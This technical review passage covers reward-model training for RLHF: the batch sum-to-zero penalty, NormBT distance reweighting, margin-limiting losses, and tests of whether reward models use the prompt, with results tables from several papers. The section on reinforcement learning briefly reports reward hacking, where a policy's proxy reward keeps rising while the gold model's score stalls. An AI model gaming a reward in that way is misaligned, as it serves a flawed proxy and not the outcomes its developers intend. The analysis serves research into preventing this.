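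The penalty could still reduce some of the spread indirectly, because a batch is a random sample and its mean fluctuates even if the overall mean is zero. Averaged over many batches, r̄² equals the square of the overall mean plus V/B, where V is the variance across pairs of a pair's average score. The penalty therefore discourages a model from scoring both router answers around +8 and both poems around −8. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on such offsets, just as it does not depend on the constant b. With λ = 0.001 and B = 128 pairs per batch, the weight on V is only about 0.000008, but the main loss does not directly oppose reducing V. The penalty does not limit the spread within a pair.

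Hong and colleagues' measurements are more convincing evidence than the formula that BSR controls dispersion, though they don't establish the mechanism. In both 3-billion-parameter models, hidden-state norms varied much less with the penalty than without it. The range of the norms also stayed about the same across four test sets with the penalty, but shifted from one set to another without it.

### Tests against a gold model

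To test whether this helps, Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They took 51,200 prompts, picked two responses for each at random, and had an existing reward model, ArmoRM, decide which was better. ArmoRM thus served as the gold model. The four test sets were

- the same prompts with the two remaining responses;
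- new prompts with responses from the same pool of models;
- the same prompts with responses from four new models (from the Gemma, OLMo, SmolLM and Mistral families);
- new prompts and new models together.

The score is accuracy on the first set and Kendall's τ on the others. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders as ArmoRM does, minus the share that it orders the other way, so a τ of 0.6 means that the two agree on 80% of the pairs. Each cell below gives the result for the plain loss, then for BSR with λ = 0.001.

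| Reward model | Familiar prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.813 / 0.813 | 0.616 / 0.620 | 0.512 / 0.525 | 0.507 / 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.842 / 0.842 | 0.684 / 0.685 | 0.560 / 0.562 | 0.557 / 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.848 / 0.849 | 0.679 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.640 | 0.609 / 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.850 / 0.854 | 0.705 / 0.720 | 0.592 / 0.599 | 0.587 / 0.611 |

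The improvement is consistent but small. The largest gain in τ, 0.024, corresponds to about 1.2 more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gains practically nothing. Hong and colleagues point out that the benefit grows with model size within each family. Responses from unfamiliar models lower τ by much more than the penalty raises it. When the test moves from new prompts alone to new prompts and new responding models, τ for Qwen2.5-3B falls by 0.118 with the plain loss and by 0.110 with BSR.

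They also tried three other losses, which help test the dispersion hypothesis. One adds terms that push every chosen score up and every rejected score down, which should increase dispersion. It did worse than the plain loss in every test, as the hypothesis predicts. Another, a hinge loss, stops pushing the scores apart once the margin reaches a set value. This should have helped a good deal if runaway margins were the main problem, but on responses from new models it did slightly better than the plain loss for the two Llama models and slightly worse for the two Qwen models.

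The third loss divides the margin by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), so scaling up the rewards does not reduce the loss. It had the worst results everywhere. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and that a soft limit is better than removing it. But the poor results could also come from another flaw in the loss, which is that the ratio is largest when the two scores are exact opposites, even if both answers are good and should not get opposite scores.

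### RM-Bench and reinforcement learning

For a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 curated pairs released by the developer Skywork. For the plain loss, they used the model Skywork had published instead of training their own. They compared the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents responses in both plain and elaborate styles. The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs, the right response does in the easy pairs, and the styles match in the normal pairs.

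| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

As λ increases, the overall score stays the same, but the model gains accuracy on pairs where style is misleading and loses it on pairs where style helps, as one would expect if it relied less on style. The Skywork model's different training recipe probably does not explain this shift, because the run with λ = 0.0001 nearly matches the Skywork model and the trend continues as λ increases further. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the developer's goals. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by RM-Bench's creators that hard accuracy correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while easy accuracy barely correlates with it.

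Hong and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions over which the states spread. It is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's singular values, after scaling these to sum to 1. The effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench for Skywork's model, and 33.5 and 33.6 for the BSR model. The researchers interpret the increase in Skywork's model as a sign of overfitting, since training confined familiar responses to fewer directions than unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but the two models have nearly the same effective rank on RM-Bench, and there is no run with a tiny λ here to rule out the difference in training recipe as the cause.

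The reinforcement-learning tests trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. In the first test, the reward models were the 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on ArmoRM's labels. With both the plain and the BSR reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising. ArmoRM's score also rose throughout training with the BSR reward model, but with the plain one it stalled in the second half, which is reward hacking in the usual sense.

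In the second test, Hong and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and the win rate is corrected for length.

| Policy | Average response length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with Skywork's reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
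| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's main results are a 40% cut in answer length and a 7% relative gain in win rate. The cut is measured against the policy before reinforcement learning, and it is almost as large (39%) against the policy trained with Skywork's model. It also fits the RM-Bench results, since elaborate answers tend to be long. The win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. This gain of 0.6 percentage points is equivalent to about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is too small to count as evidence of better answers.

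These results make it harder to explain why the penalty helps. The policy produced two responses per prompt, and RLOO scored each by how much its reward exceeded the other's, which cancelled any offset common to both. The tests on ranked responses are also unaffected by such offsets, so centring the rewards cannot have helped directly in either case. The penalty must have changed the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, which it can affect only through the weights that all responses share.

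### A re-test that found no effect

Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty when training a reward model from gemma-2b-it on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The model's average score on RewardBench was 72.23 with the penalty and 72.25 without it.

| RewardBench category | Plain loss | With BSR |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.25 | 95.25 |
| Chat Hard | 40.35 | 40.35 |
| Safety | 77.97 | 78.92 |
| Reasoning | 75.41 | 74.40 |

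The changes in Safety and Reasoning are too small to mean much. When Xie and colleagues compared the plain loss with their own method over five seeds each, the standard error of the difference was still 0.5 points on Safety and 2.1 on Reasoning. The identical scores on Chat and Chat Hard are more informative because they suggest the penalty barely changed the model. Chat Hard is the category most like RM-Bench's hard pairs, where Hong and colleagues saw their largest gains.

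The simplest explanation is that λ was too small. Xie and colleagues do not report the value they used, and λ = 0.0001 also had almost no effect in the RM-Bench results above. Model size is another plausible explanation, because BSR had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2b-it is only slightly larger. If either explanation is right, the two papers hardly disagree, especially since the average RM-Bench score did not change in the original experiments.

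The training set-up may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas Adam-type optimisers rescale gradients, which can amplify a weak signal that the main loss doesn't oppose. Their batches held 256 pairs instead of 128, which would halve the indirect pressure on pair averages if the software averaged over the whole batch.

The labels also differed in consistency. ArmoRM's labels all come from one scoring function, so they are consistent, and a reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins. Unified-Feedback merges several datasets, whose labels can conflict. If one in five labels contradicts the other four on similar pairs, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4, and any further growth raises it. The penalty may therefore have had less runaway growth to restrain on Unified-Feedback, although Xie and colleagues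 found that the average representation distance shifted substantially during training.

Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether uneven norms make reward models generalise poorly. Xie and colleagues added a layer-normalisation step, which rescales every hidden state to a standard size, just before the reward head. The RewardBench average was again 72.25, so evening out the norms made no difference to overall accuracy in a 2-billion-parameter model on this data. Larger models might behave differently, but the result is evidence against uneven norms being the main cause of poor generalisation.

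### Limiting the margin itself

Other methods limit the margin within a pair, which the sum-to-zero penalty does not limit. The oldest is label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with a probability of, for example, 90%. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, so training reduces larger margins. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing lowered the RewardBench average from 72.25 to 69.95 for gemma-2b-it and from 75.24 to 74.39 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Limiting the margin is evidently not enough to make a reward model generalise better.

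Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use labels that also record how strong a preference is, on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their reward model learns a set of thresholds along with the scores, and the margin should fall between the two thresholds that enclose the annotator's label. They prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so there is no finite optimum. In their training runs, the thresholds kept growing when nothing was done to prevent it.

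The remedy is a penalty on the squared thresholds, which does not penalize the rewards. It keeps the upper threshold for pairs labelled "slightly better" from drifting upwards, so a margin above that threshold raises the loss. The strongest label has no upper threshold, so a larger margin on those pairs still lowers the loss, as it does under Bradley–Terry. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore keep raising the margins of those pairs alone.

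Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this method and with the plain loss, then compared the results on RewardBench. The number of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 433 to 282. The average margin on those pairs fell from 3.827 to 0.501, and the largest fell from about 20 to under 2.5. The scale of a reward is arbitrary, so dividing every score by eight would shrink the average error margin by about as much without changing any ranking. The smaller margins therefore do not by themselves show, as the researchers suggest, that the model is now wrong only on ambiguous cases. A fair comparison would measure each model's margins on wrongly ranked pairs relative to its margins on correctly ranked ones. The drop in the number of errors does not depend on scale, though part of it may come from the extra information in the graded labels, which the plain loss ignores.

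A Bayesian approach sets the limit explicitly. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that reads N example comparisons before it scores a new pair, and so can adapt to different preferences. It outputs a probability distribution over how likely the chosen response is to win. The loss rewards confidence in the label but also charges for the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform one, with weight λ/N. The best possible distribution is the one that a statistician would get from one imaginary vote for each response plus N/λ votes for the chosen one. The optimal margin is therefore

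m = ln(1 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the optimum is 2.4 for one example and 5.1 for sixteen, so the model can be more confident when it is trained on more evidence. The optimum is finite for every finite N and applies to each pair separately. A pair scoring +10 and −10 would be far above this limit, even though its sum-to-zero penalty is zero.

To test whether the KL term matters, Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the labels on a share of the example comparisons and measured how closely the share of the model's answers that reversed matched the share of labels reversed. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 with a constant weight and 0.10 with the weight λ/N. This is good evidence that the term helps the model follow its examples, but it doesn't show that the term helps the model score unfamiliar responses well.

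The same paper also reports using the reward models to train policies on mathematics problems, with eight examples each time. The reward model with the looser limit, λ = 0.1 (optimal margin 4.4), produced a policy that solved 53.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. The policy trained with λ = 0.5 (optimal margin 2.8) solved 50.2%, slightly below the 50.4% that Hong, Tang and Wang got by checking final answers without a reward model.

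## Why dissimilar response pairs dominate training, and reweighting pairs by distance

Hong and colleagues designed the sum-to-zero penalty because they thought training drives the chosen and rejected hidden states too far apart. The distance between these states also affects how much a reward model learns from each pair. If the model ranks the responses in two pairs equally badly, the pair whose hidden states are further apart usually changes the model's weights more. Xie and colleagues argue that pairs with obvious differences therefore dominate training, while pairs that differ by one logical error hardly influence it.

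One RewardBench pair consists of two Go functions that turn grade-point averages into letter grades. Both are about thirty lines long, and they differ only at the lowest grade, where the correct function returns "E" and the wrong one returns "E+". In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so almost every word differs.

### How distance affects the size of an update

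The length of the head's gradient is the error σ(−m) times the representation distance d. With an error of 0.5, a pair at distance 2 has a head gradient of length 1, and a pair at distance 20 has one of length 10.

Distance affects the layers below less directly. The loss pushes the two hidden states in opposite directions with equal strength, whatever d is. But both texts pass through the same weights, and almost any weight change that raises the score of the correct Go function also raises the score of the wrong one, so the two pushes nearly cancel.

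To turn this into a formula, Xie and colleagues assume that J_chosen and J_rejected, which describe how each hidden state responds to the weights, differ by at most C times d, for some constant C. The length of the whole gradient is then at most

σ(−m) × d × √(1 + C²‖w‖²).

This assumption can fail. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number, h = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both weights are 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 1, so the distance between their hidden states is zero, and under the assumption the pair could not change the weights. But the first hidden state depends only on θ₁ and the second only on θ₂, so a single training step can separate them by raising one weight and lowering the other.

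The assumption is plausible for the two Go functions, which share almost all their tokens and so go through almost the same computation. It is less plausible for two differently worded answers that happen to have similar hidden states. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so it does not imply that distant pairs have large gradients.

Xie and colleagues tested how well distance predicts gradient size by correlating d with the length of the full gradient of the score difference. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training, so distance explained less than half of the variance in gradient length. After some training, the correlation was 0.93.

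These correlations support using distance as a rough stand-in for gradient size, but they probably overstate how well it works. The full gradient includes the head's part, whose length is d by definition, so some of the correlation is automatic. A few very distant pairs can also produce a high correlation even if distance is a poor predictor among close pairs, which matter most here.

### Gradients at equal error

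To separate the two factors, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by score difference, so that the error was almost constant within each group. In every group, the gradient grew with distance. Among the four RewardBench categories, Reasoning pairs, which include the Go functions, had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient, while Safety and Chat pairs were much further apart.

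This is good evidence that distance matters, but it does not establish the paper's claim that distance "dominates" the learning signal, because the error can vary just as widely. In the example above, suppose the model learns to rank the distant pair while the close pair's error stays at 0.5. The distant pair has the larger head gradient until its margin reaches about 2.9, where its error is 0.05 and the size of its gradient is 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as for the close pair. Beyond that margin, the close pair has the larger gradient.

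The imbalance is therefore greatest early in training, before the model can rank the obvious pairs. The early imbalance could still have a lasting effect because these reward models train for only one pass through the data.

### NormBT

The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/d, where d is the distance between the two responses' hidden states and μ is a running mean of d. After each batch, μ moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean distance. NormBT treats the weight μ/d as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise training could lower the loss just by moving hidden states apart.

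With μ = 10, the close pair in the example gets a weight of 5 and the distant pair a weight of 0.5, so their head gradients of 1 and 10 both become 5. The distant pair's margin still rises more, because a head update changes a pair's own margin by the length of the update times d. With a step size of 0.01, the plain loss raises the close pair's margin by 0.02 and the distant pair's by 2, while NormBT raises them by 0.1 and 1, reducing the ratio from 100 to 10.

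NormBT changes how much each pair counts, but not which feature the model learns from a given pair. In the earlier example with length and relevance, the responses in every pair differed by 2 units of length and 1 unit of relevance, so every pair had the same distance, √5. NormBT would give them all a weight of 1, and the head would still learn length first. NormBT can reduce a reward model's reliance on a simple feature only if that feature mostly distinguishes the responses in distant pairs.

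### Results on RewardBench

Xie and colleagues trained gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of 80,000 pairs, one sampled from Unified-Feedback and the other the curated Skywork collection. NormBT raised the RewardBench average in all four combinations of model and dataset. The table below covers three of them, and each cell gives the result for the plain loss, then for NormBT.

| Base model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
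|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 95.25 / 95.81 | 40.35 / 39.80 | 77.97 / 77.97 | 75.41 / 80.71 | 72.25 / 73.57 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 81.28 / 83.80 | 73.36 / 73.46 | 82.43 / 82.50 | 77.46 / 80.71 | 78.63 / 80.12 |
| Llama, Skywork | 86.03 / 83.80 | 78.29 / 78.73 | 89.86 / 88.78 | 67.05 / 74.60 | 80.31 / 81.48 |

In the fourth setting, Llama on Unified-Feedback, the paper prints a baseline average of 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70. If the category scores are right, NormBT's gain is about half a point larger than the printed average implies, and label smoothing lowered this model's average by 0.3 points rather than the 0.85 implied by the figures in the previous section.

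Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the theory predicts. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, the changes in the other three categories cancel out almost exactly. The Llama model trained on Skywork gained 7.6 points in Reasoning but lost 2.2 in Chat and 1.1 in Safety, where the pairs are further apart.

The Reasoning gain also appeared in repeated runs. With 40,000 training pairs and five random seeds per method, mean Reasoning accuracy rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, or about two and a half standard errors, and the overall average rose from 68.2 to 69.6. Single runs are less reliable. When μ moved three tenths of the way towards each batch's mean instead of one tenth, the average fell from 73.57 to 72.53, although such a change should matter little with 256 pairs per batch.

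Xie and colleagues also looked at the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly. NormBT's extra correct answers came mostly from pairs whose hidden states were close together in the original gemma-2b-it. At larger distances, NormBT still did somewhat better than the plain loss after training on Unified-Feedback, and about the same after training on Skywork.

Xie and colleagues also tried the opposite weighting, adapting a score from active learning (the study of which examples are most worth labelling) to put more weight on distant pairs. This had the opposite effect, lowering Reasoning from 75.41 to 72.90 and raising Safety from 77.97 to 78.99. Together with the analysis of disagreements, this result makes it likely that NormBT helps for the stated reason, though the opposite weighting was run only once.

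### Margins, label smoothing and other alternatives

Unified-Feedback includes response ratings, so a developer can also weight pairs by how much higher the chosen response is rated. One method subtracts this rating gap from the score difference inside the sigmoid, and another multiplies the loss by the gap. The table gives results for Gemma on Unified-Feedback, first without NormBT and then with it.

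| Loss | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.41 / 80.71 | 72.25 / 73.57 |
| Rating gap subtracted | 72.98 / 77.02 | 71.23 / 72.30 |
| Rating gap as multiplier | 78.09 / 80.83 | 72.53 / 73.36 |
| Label smoothing | 72.28 / 80.96 | 69.95 / 73.46 |

NormBT helped in every case, most of all with label smoothing. Xie and colleagues suggest that label smoothing hurts Reasoning because it weakens all updates, including those from close pairs, which are already weak. None of the combinations had a higher average than NormBT alone, though two were marginally better in Reasoning.

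Layer normalisation lowered the Reasoning score to 73.22 and left the average unchanged. It makes hidden states similar in size, but two states of the same size can still be close together or far apart. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of a whole batch's gradient, raised Reasoning to 77.96 and the average to 72.69. Its gain in Reasoning is almost half of NormBT's, even though clipping does not change the relative influence of pairs within a batch. Some of NormBT's advantage over the plain loss may therefore come from steadier training.

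The layer-normalisation result may be unreliable, because an earlier version of the paper listed exactly the same five scores for layer normalisation and for a tighter gradient cap. One of the two rows was probably a copying error. If it was the layer-normalisation row, the previous section's evidence against uneven norms is weaker than it looked.

Removing the running mean μ lowered the average score to 67.78 and the Reasoning score to 65.04, both far below the scores with the plain loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to typical distances shifting during training, which changes the strength of the updates unless the running mean compensates. But the learning rate may explain much of the drop. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, so multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every step by the same constant. If distances average 10, weighting pairs by 1/d instead of μ/d makes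 the steps about ten times smaller. Unless they raised the learning rate to compensate, the model may have learned too slowly.

Other distance measures also did worse than the plain loss. Cosine similarity gave an average of 71.88, and the distance between hidden states averaged over all tokens gave 69.68. This fits the theory, because the reward head uses only the last token's hidden state and its gradient depends on Euclidean distance.

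### Harder benchmarks and best-of-n

Xie and colleagues tested one NormBT model and its plain counterpart on three harder benchmarks. With NormBT, the average on RewardBench 2 rose from 30.1 to 34.2, with the largest gain, from 23.8 to 31.9, on following precise instructions. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 57.9% to 59.0%. The average on Preference Proxy Evaluations, which is meant to predict how well a policy will perform after RLHF, rose from 50.8 to 51.3. That average excludes the benchmark's human-preference pairs, on which accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.3%.

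Both models are weak by these measures. NormBT raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 29.5% to 32.5%, so the model still scores the elaborate wrong answer higher about two times in three. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 84.6% to 83.8%.

Reweighting can shift this balance much further if the weights target style directly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weight each training pair by its estimated effect on RM-Bench. To estimate this effect, they sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and check whether the copies with a lower loss on a given training pair also have a lower loss on the benchmark's hard pairs. They then train a new reward model with more weight on the pairs that should improve accuracy on hard pairs at the expense of accuracy on easy ones.

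With a 9-billion-parameter model and five seeds, this raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%, lowered easy accuracy by 14.0 points and left the overall score almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain is not evidence of better performance on unfamiliar data. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points. The gain still suggests that NormBT has only a small effect on reliance on style because distance is a crude guide to which pairs cause that reliance.

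The best-of-n test was closer to how developers use reward models. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, Xie and colleagues used a reward model to pick one of up to 402 responses, then scored that response with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. NormBT's picks had higher gold scores than every baseline's. However, the gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it may share errors that the smaller reward models learned from the same labels. The researchers did not train a policy against the NormBT model, so it is unknown how well it resists reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

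A separate comparison found no benefit when the test pairs came from the same family of datasets as the training pairs. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a much smaller model, on about 100,000 pairs with each loss. Over three seeds, accuracy on 22,561 held-out pairs averaged 74.6% with both. This is compatible with the original results, where NormBT's clearest gains were on near-identical code and mathematics pairs from a different source. But it suggests that NormBT would help little when a developer's data contain few such pairs. The benefit for larger reward models is also uncertain, because the largest model in the original experiments had only 3 billion parameters.

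### Mislabelled pairs and the effect on drift

Two responses can be close together because the model has not learned to represent an important difference between them, as with the Go functions, or because there is no important difference. In the second case the label may be nearly random, and NormBT gives the pair more weight. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They removed pairs with identical ratings and argue that most of the remaining close pairs in their curated data are hard but meaningful.

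That may not be true of other datasets. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, recommend choosing dissimilar pairs for annotation because people label them more reliably. They also got better results from dissimilar pairs than from similar ones when training policies with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. This evidence concerns policies, and which pairs to label rather than how to weight them, but noisy labels on close pairs would be a problem for a reward model too.

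A very close pair can also get a very large weight, such as 100 when d is 0.1 and μ is 10. The head's gradient stays moderate because its length is still the error times μ. In the layers below, keeping the gradient moderate depends on the assumption that close hidden states respond similarly to changes in the weights. Where that assumption fails, as in the two-input example, NormBT scales up a gradient that was not small. Capping the weight would limit the damage from these pairs and from mislabelled ones.

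NormBT also has no term that keeps hidden states near their starting values, so we have little reason to expect it to reduce representation drift overall. In the worked example, the two head gradients add up to 11 under the plain loss and 10 under NormBT, but the close pair contributes half of the total instead of about a tenth. In the layers below, the total could rise if gradients are not proportional to distance, because the two weights, 5 and 0.5, average 2.75. In general, the mean of μ/d is at least 1 if μ is the true mean distance.

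Xie and colleagues plot representation distances during training for the plain loss and its margin and label-smoothing variants, but not for NormBT. They do not measure drift for any of these losses. Their results support the view that NormBT changes which pairs drive the drift. Testing whether it also reduces the drift would require comparing each trained model's hidden states with the starting checkpoint's on the same texts.

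## Do trained reward models still use the prompt?

The two responses in a preference pair often differ in so many ways that a reward model could tell the chosen one from the rejected one without reading the prompt. If reward training encourages the model to ignore the prompt, the final-layer hidden state may represent only the response and lose information about whether it answers the question.

### What the loss leaves untaught

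One can split a reward model's score into three parts:

r(x, y) = g(x) + f(y) + c(x, y)

Here g depends only on the prompt, f only on the response, and c on how well the two fit together. To make the split unique, let c average to zero over all prompts for any one response, and over all responses for any one prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so g cancels and the margin is

m = F + C, where F = f(y_chosen) − f(y_rejected) and C = c(x, y_chosen) − c(x, y_rejected).

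The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss is −σ(−m) with respect to both F and C. Training therefore pushes both up equally hard, and the gradient becomes small once their sum, m, is large, even if most of that sum comes from only one of them.

In the router example, suppose the model has learned a strong general preference for short instructions, with F = 2, but only a little about fit to the prompt, with C = 0.5. The margin is 2.5, the loss is 0.08, and the gradient with respect to C has a magnitude of only 0.076. If a user then asks how home wireless networking developed, the long answer is the right one. Fit to the prompt now favours the long answer by 0.5, but the general preference still favours the short one by 2, so the model scores the instructions for pressing the reset button 1.5 higher.

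The router pair doesn't reveal this error. If the training data also contained the history question with the same two responses and the opposite label, the loss on that pair would be 1.70. Together the two pairs would push F down with a strength of 0.74 and C up with a strength of 0.89, about twelve times the push from the router pair alone. Preference datasets contain few such reversals, because a response typically appears in only one comparison.

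F is probably easier to raise than C, because judging fit means comparing two texts. But a pretrained language model already relates answers to questions, since that helps it predict the next word. The theory therefore predicts that reward training does little to strengthen c when f already separates the pairs, and not that c disappears. It also doesn't follow that f is all bias, because clear writing and true statements are worth something under most prompts. (The theory concerns reward models only, and a separate bound on the mutual information between prompts and responses applies to policies.)

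The prompt-only part g matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did this with six reward models, keeping 30% of the responses. It then repeated the selection after reducing each score by the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. The mean human rating of the kept responses fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest falls came from models trained only on pairs, so these models' score differences between prompts carry useful information even though the pairwise loss does not constrain g.

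### Separating the prompt-free part of a margin

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs that a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, makes little use of the prompt. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with random others, and recomputed the reward margin between the two responses. The new margins were still centred on the original values.

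They then looked for a way to measure F for a single pair. Averaging each response's score over many prompts doesn't work well, because one extreme score can dominate. In their example, the first response scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the others, while the second scores zero on that prompt and 1 on the others. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response is better almost every time. Mao and colleagues therefore average preference probabilities instead of scores. They define the prompt-free gap d as the number that satisfies

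average over prompts of σ(m(x) − d) = 1/2,

where m(x) is the pair's margin under prompt x. After subtracting d, the model has no overall preference between the two responses, and the remainder, m(x) − d, is the prompt-related gap. The left-hand side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without a second model.

Mao and colleagues justify the d above using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They require that preference labels drawn from the prompt-related part share no mutual information with the model's prompt-free preference, and that they otherwise be as informative as possible. They prove that d solves this problem.

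In principle, the average runs over the prompts that could have produced both responses. That distribution is usually unknown, so Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among other sampled prompts. The result depends heavily on p. Suppose the router pair has a margin of 4 under its own prompt and −1 under the one other sampled prompt. With p = 0.5, the prompt-free gap is 1.5 and the prompt-related gap is 2.5. With p = 0.9, they are 3.5 and 0.5, although the model and its scores are the same. The split can help rank pairs within a dataset, but it is a poor absolute measure of how much a model uses the prompt.

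### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training pairs. At each step they compute d for every pair in a batch, train on the pairs below a threshold, and return the rest to the dataset, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. The threshold is a moving average of the value of d that best divides each batch into low and high groups. They therefore postpone pairs that the model already ranks correctly from the response alone, and train on those where f scores the rejected response higher.

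The first tests of pair selection used a 1-billion-parameter model and deliberately flawed data. In one dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-related gaps grew gradually, but the prompt-free gaps of those pairs grew much faster. Selecting pairs raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8.

The second dataset tests more directly whether the model uses the prompt. Mao and colleagues copied pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response to each copy's prompt, and reversed the label, so that only the prompt distinguished a copy from its original. Based on the router calculation, such reversals should increase C. But ordinary training produced a model that preferred the originally rejected responses regardless of the prompt, and its RewardBench average was 46.4, below chance. Reversing labels evidently does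 not guarantee that a small model will learn to use the prompt.

With selection, the average was 51.6, close to the 52.0 of a model trained only on the original pairs. But the method reached this score by favouring the original pairs over the copies, so the recovery may come more from filtering than from better use of the prompt.

On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, selection raised the RewardBench average from 0.72 to 0.82 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.66 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, over three seeds. In a separate test, reward models trained on another dataset picked the best of 32 responses from an unchanged policy, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

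The gains are large, but they don't establish that the models use the prompt more. If p is close to 1, the prompt-free gap is almost the whole margin, so the method mostly selects pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly. Concentrating on difficult pairs could help for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

A simpler test is to delete the prompt and see what changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with four mathematics reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These models learn to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than which of two responses people prefer, so g does not cancel in their training.

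Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question and measured the absolute change in score after altering the input. Deleting only the question generally changed the scores least, and it also kept the ranking of solutions most stable. Giving a solution the wrong question changed the scores more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them more still, especially on grade-school problems. Of all the deletions, removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer changed the scores most.

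They then used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks, with 16 candidates for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained on final answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
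| Llama 8B, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models assess whether a solution is coherent, with little need to understand the problem.

The last column does not fit that conclusion well. A model that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whichever question it received. But with the wrong question, the Skywork 7B model lost nearly all of its improvement, and both Llama models did worse than no selection. Deleting a question is also different from ignoring it, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and makes the goal clear, so a teacher could often mark it without seeing the question. The experiment does show that a mathematics reward model can rank solutions fairly well from the solutions alone.

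### Pairing a response with the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a larger test on models trained for general helpfulness. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random others, then measured the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores. In this comparison, f cancels because the response is the same, and g averages out because the other prompts are random. As a check, they replaced the response with a fixed polite reply. Its score was highest under the original prompt 19% to 21% of the time, about the 20% expected by chance.

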